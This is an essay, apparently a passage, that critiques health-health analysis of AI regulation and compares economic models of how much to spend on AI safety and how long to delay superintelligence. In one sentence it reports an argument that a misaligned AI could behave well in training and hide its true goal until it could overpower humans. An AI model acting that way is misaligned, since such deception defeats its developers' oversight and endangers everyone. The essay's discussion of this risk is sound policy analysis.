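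His example is an imaginary rule that costs businesses $1 billion now and saves 50 lives five years later. He sets the cutoff at $75 million, a figure he and a coauthor used in a book chapter, *How Risk Analysis Can Improve Wisconsin Regulations and Save Lives* (Broughel and Chambers 2023). They averaged two estimates, $108.6 million from the indirect method and $38.6 million from their own statistical study of regulation and mortality in the American states, and rounded the result up. The estimates differ by a factor of almost three, and averaging them doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

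At $75 million per death, the rule causes about 13 deaths and saves 50 people. Broughel then lets the cost grow by assuming that businesses would have invested $750 million of the money at 7 percent a year and that people would have consumed the other $250 million. He also raises the $75 million cutoff by 2 percent a year, because incomes rise. The lost investment grows faster than the cutoff, so the expected deaths keep increasing while the number of people saved stays at 50. Broughel concludes that after about ten years the rule causes more deaths than it prevents.

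On the most natural reading, his inputs give a much later date. With money in millions of dollars, the expected deaths after *t* years are

(250 + 750 × 1.07^t) ÷ (75 × 1.02^t)

After ten years this is $1,725 million divided by $91.4 million, or about 19 deaths. The figure does not reach 50 until year 33.

The book chapter probably explains the difference. Broughel and Chambers assume that investors reinvest part of each year's return and consume the rest. Including that consumption is reasonable, and it brings the date forward to year 28. But their worked example calculates consumption as a share of the whole fund, although they define it as a share of that year's return. Doing the same for the AI rule reproduces Broughel's figure, but it means that people spend a quarter of the fund every year while the fund still grows by 7 percent. The investment would have to earn about 34 percent a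 year.

| What counts as lost | Expected deaths after 10 years | Year in which deaths reach 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The initial cost, with the invested part growing at 7 percent | 19 | 33 |
| The same, plus the part of each year's return that people would have consumed | 22 | 28 |
| The initial cost and its growth, plus a quarter of the whole fund each year | 49 | 11 |

The same mistake affects the chapter's own example, a $250 million rule that saves 35 lives. Broughel and Chambers calculate that the cumulative deaths caused by the rule overtake the lives it saves in year 22. If people consume only part of the return, the crossover comes in year 43. The result also depends heavily on the rate of return. Broughel writes that he has previously argued for 5 to 6 percent, which would move the crossover for the AI rule from year 28 to between years 35 and 46.

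Even with the date corrected, the method has a more basic problem. Whenever investments grow faster than the cutoff, the deaths it attributes to a single cost eventually exceed any fixed number of lives saved. A $1 billion rule that saved 10,000 people would count as harmful after about 140 years. The calculation assumes, for each date, that people would have cashed in the entire lost fund and spent it that year. The figure of 50 deaths in year 33 therefore depends on investors leaving the money untouched for 33 years and then spending it all.

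Broughel and Chambers suggest that lawmakers could respond to such reversals by making rules expire before the harm arrives. That could help with a rule that imposes new costs every year, but not in the AI example, where businesses spend the whole billion at the start.

They compound the cost but not the benefit on the ground that people can reinvest money but not lives. Yet survivors go on to work, save and invest, and the chapter tells analysts to deduct their earnings from a rule's cost. Broughel omits this deduction from the AI example, though it would make little difference there. If each of the 50 survivors earned $60,000 a year, they would earn $3 million in total, while $750 million invested at 7 percent returns more than $50 million in its first year. For a rule that saved lives cheaply, the survivors' earnings could exceed the whole cost, and there would be no net loss to compound.

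### Rules with other purposes

Broughel acknowledges that many AI regulations save no lives because they have a different purpose. By his test, such a rule always raises mortality, since it costs money and saves no lives.

AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports estimates from economists who assessed a set of California privacy rules. They expected each affected business to need 120 hours for its first year of risk assessments, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. The state's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, and the economists considered cases in which a quarter, half or all of them had to do the assessments. The first-year total is therefore between about $89 million and $354 million. At one death per $75 million in costs, the assessments would cause between one and five deaths.

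This counts only staff time. Thierer would add the loss from products that companies abandon or never start, which may well be larger but is much harder to estimate. The number of deaths also depends on who ends up paying, and could be close to zero if the cost comes out of large companies' profits.

Even if five deaths is the right figure, it doesn't settle whether the rules are worth having, because people accept small risks of death for many things they value. By the same arithmetic, a state that spends $75 million on parks or courts also causes one death. Broughel and Chambers accept much of this. They write that saving no lives is not necessarily a drawback in a rule with another purpose, and that adopting a policy that raises mortality is a value judgment. They want officials to know the estimated number of deaths when deciding.

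If officials already compare a rule's costs and benefits in dollars, adding the deaths estimated by the indirect method would count the same loss twice. Those deaths come from health care that people give up. The dollar cost already includes that care, because it is part of what the lost money would have bought.

The test can also treat a missing estimate as zero. Broughel and Chambers conclude that a Wisconsin rule on stormwater permits raises mortality, because the state's Department of Natural Resources did not claim that it would save lives. But the department had not estimated how many lives the rule would save. The same problem is likely with AI, where regulators often have no long record of past harm. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, warns that inaccurate medical AI can lead to misdiagnosis and the wrong treatment. A rule that required developers to test such systems might well save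 lives, but if regulators could not estimate how many, the test would count it as saving none.

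## Catastrophic AI risk and the deaths caused by delay

Health-health analysis gives a very different answer when a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that could kill everyone. In an invented example, a rule costs Americans $30 billion. At $108.5 million per death, the midpoint of Broughel and Viscusi's range for 2019, the lost income would cause about 276 expected deaths. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, lowering its probability by 0.8 in a million would prevent the same number. A larger reduction would save lives on balance. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the rule would only have to reduce that chance by about one part in 12,000 to offset the deaths it causes.

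The choice of cutoff hardly matters at this scale. With the lowest direct estimate, about $8 million per death, the rule breaks even if it reduces the risk by 11 in a million. A cost-benefit test with a VSL of $10 million requires 3,000 expected lives saved, or a reduction of about 9 in a million, roughly ten times the reduction required under health-health analysis. Nobody can measure changes in risk this small, so the dispute becomes less about what the rule costs than about whether it lowers the risk at all.

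### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would spend

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all, because many available measures pass a standard cost-benefit test that counts only the lives of people alive today. Many other arguments for such spending appeal to the vast number of people who would otherwise never be born. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot use that argument, because it would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk.

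The calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, 3 percent of an engineered pandemic and 5 percent of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 percent chance of an event that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Because such an event might not kill all of the world's 9 billion people, the calculation puts the average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. For AI alone, the figure is a little under 0.6 percent.

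Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three and mention reasons to think the danger is lower this decade than it will be later. But their case doesn't depend on precise figures, because even if the AI figure were ten times too high, the risk would still be about 700 times the break-even figure for the $30 billion rule.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones points out that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death.

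In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for about ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses values he considers low for all three (0.01, 1 percent and 180). The right-hand side is then 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on safety.

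Jones's full calculation gives much larger figures. He assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which no amount of money can eliminate, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones places no value on future generations in any of these calculations.

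Even the 15.8 percent figure passes a health-health test. It comes to about $4.6 trillion a year, which would cause some 420,000 deaths over the decade at one death per $108.5 million. Lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point would prevent about 1.1 million expected deaths in the United States alone. The $108.5 million cutoff was estimated for small losses and may not hold for one this large, but it would have to fall by more than half to change the result.

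The calculation's weak point is that Jones has no data on how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, so he tries nearly the whole range of possibilities. The Covid comparison doesn't establish the right amount to spend either, since he concedes there is little sense that the 4 percent was optimal. He also assumes that companies will develop AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. His calculation leaves out the further harm a rule would do by slowing AI down.

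### Trial and error, and "Pascal's mugging"

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to relying on trial and error because nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. Thierer quotes this objection and makes an exception to permissionless innovation for catastrophic harms. Wildavsky's theory also fails for existential risks, since it requires that one part of a system can break without bringing down the rest.

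Trial and error could still help if smaller failures come first. Broughel presumes in *Rules for Robots* that there would be early signs of trouble before an AI apocalypse. But people can learn from small failures only if these resemble the large one. They might not, according to Shulman and Thornley, because an AI system whose real goal differs from what its developers intended would have reason to perform well in training and hide that goal until AI systems were powerful enough to defeat any human response.

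Broughel's main reply is that arguments from extinction can seem to justify any expense, however slightly it reduces the probability of disaster. He calls such arguments "Pascal's mugging", which is also the title of a 2009 paper by Bostrom. A government that accepted them could bankrupt itself chasing dangers that don't exist. In such cases, Broughel would therefore rely less on cost-benefit analysis and ask for evidence that the danger exists and that the proposed remedy works. Given such evidence, he accepts that there may be good reasons to spend heavily.

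This is unconvincing as a complaint about the size of the risk. A 1 percent chance is not remote, and Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Those estimates are opinions and could be badly wrong, but they are far higher than one in a million.

The complaint is much stronger against claims about what a particular rule achieves. Nobody can verify that a licensing scheme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and if so small a reduction is enough to justify a rule, supporters can justify almost any rule by asserting that it helps. Yet Broughel's standard of evidence would also exclude the deaths attributed to regulation. If 276 of 340 million Americans die, each person's added risk is 0.8 in a million, which no study could detect either.

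Broughel also argues that precaution can increase the danger. A pause might hold back careful developers while hostile states and criminals carry on, and worldwide surveillance to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. He cites golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Regulation may have delayed it by up to ten years and so caused many deaths. A low break-even figure is not a reason to adopt a rule that could raise the risk of extinction as easily as lower it.

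Broughel then compares prevention with resilience in eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Resilience is better in four and prevention is never clearly better, so he makes resilience the default. But in those four scenarios AGI is impossible, harmless, or beyond the reach of any workable policy, so there is either nothing to prevent or no way to prevent it. In the other four, where the danger is real and a remedy exists, he answers "prevention or resilience". He does accept strict controls where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, as with software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

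### Cures that arrive late

A stronger argument against delaying AI concerns medicine. If advanced AI would cure diseases that now kill millions of people a year, then postponing it means people will die waiting for those cures, whether or not the delay also lowers incomes. Thierer and his coauthors made the same argument about driverless cars.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the largest extinction risk worth accepting for the benefits of AI, which is the risk at which people would be equally well off, in expectation, with or without it. Without AI, incomes in the model grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, incomes grow by 10 percent a year, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies.

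The acceptable extinction risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. When γ is 2, a common assumption, faster growth alone justifies a risk of at most 4.9 percent. Making people infinitely rich at once raises the limit only to 7.1 percent, because money can improve their lives only so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk under 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. When γ is 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both change people's chance of staying alive.

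Longer lives therefore count for far more than higher incomes in this calculation, which weakens any argument against AI rules that rests mainly on their economic cost. When γ is 2 or more in Jones's model, higher incomes alone justify only a small risk of catastrophe.

Jones assumed the halving of mortality to see what difference it would make. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though he acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. The most important limitation is that he compares using AI with never using it. He notes that waiting may be better while the risk can still be reduced. A society that waits can have the longer lives later, although some of its present members will die before then.

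### How long to wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it isn't a safe choice for people alive today. The paper adopts a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist and leaves out those who might be born later.

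Bostrom's first model allows only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected lifespan if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

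The second model lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. The best delay in years, *t*, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe if people launch today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of death is *m₀* before a successful launch (1 in 40) and *m₁* afterwards (1 in 1,400). A negative result means launching at once. The table shows some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

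| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

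Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work progresses slowly but steadily. If it progresses very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it makes no progress, delay does not reduce the risk.

The formula also gives the risk reduction needed to justify a delay. Each person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying of something else during a year of waiting. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points. A single day's delay has to lower it by about 53 in a million, some 65 times the reduction that justified the $30 billion rule. On Bostrom's assumptions, a rule's effect on the launch date therefore matters far more than its compliance cost. A very small reduction in risk can justify a testing requirement that companies can meet without postponing anything, but a one-year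 moratorium requires a large reduction.

The required reduction is large largely because it assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch. If a launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. The required reduction would also shrink if ordinary medicine improved. In Bostrom's example, if a 90 percent drop in the rate of age-related decline were foreseeable, it might make sense to launch AGI as late as 50 years from now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

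Bostrom then tries more realistic versions. Without discounting, the best delay is 8 months for a 20 percent risk with safety improving by 10 percent a year. Discounting future years by 3 percent annually lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also value each extra year somewhat less the longer they live, the best delay is 1.1 years.

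Bostrom's most detailed models separate the years before anyone can build AGI from a pause between its creation and its general release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and once it arrives, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for a few months before slowing. The best pause is about 9 months if the risk today is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and 5 years if it is 95 percent. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The burst of progress is a guess, however, and without it there is less reason to hurry towards AGI and then pause.

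He also warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A pause could come too early, move the work to less careful developers, or become a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, although he thinks current leads are only a few months.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, several readers rejected its starting point. Jan Kulveit objected that even people who exist today want things that a count of healthy years omits, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another reader argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct.

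Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He added that concern for children is a reason to wait and concern for ageing parents is a reason to move faster. One commenter defended the approach by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms.

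Kulveit's objection seems right to me as a limit on the result, because existing people include parents who would accept an earlier death to keep a child safe.

Counting such preferences would lengthen the best delay, though nobody has calculated by how much. Counting future generations could lengthen it far more. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if their lives matter as much as ours, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

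### Whether richer societies buy more safety

One argument for speed is close to Wildavsky's. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils". As Jones summarises it, people are advanced enough to face serious danger but not yet rich enough to spend what is needed to reduce it. Faster growth could shorten this period and so improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk for a while.

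As people get richer, they get less from additional consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Growth makes them safer overall only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough and safety spending reduces the danger faster than new technology adds to it. Governments also have to do the spending, which they may not if voters ignore the risk or each country leaves others to pay. And people have to survive the more dangerous years before this spending catches up with the danger.

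AI makes the last condition harder to meet, because the technology that would speed up growth is also the source of the danger. Ordinary growth may be too slow to help. If the danger arrives within ten years, as in Jones's baseline, an extra half percentage point of annual growth would make society only about 5 percent richer by then.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument also gives little support to opponents of safety rules in general. Wildavsky argued that wealth protects people largely as a by-product of ordinary life. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, a richer society becomes safer because it chooses to pay for safety, and costly AI rules are one way it could do so.
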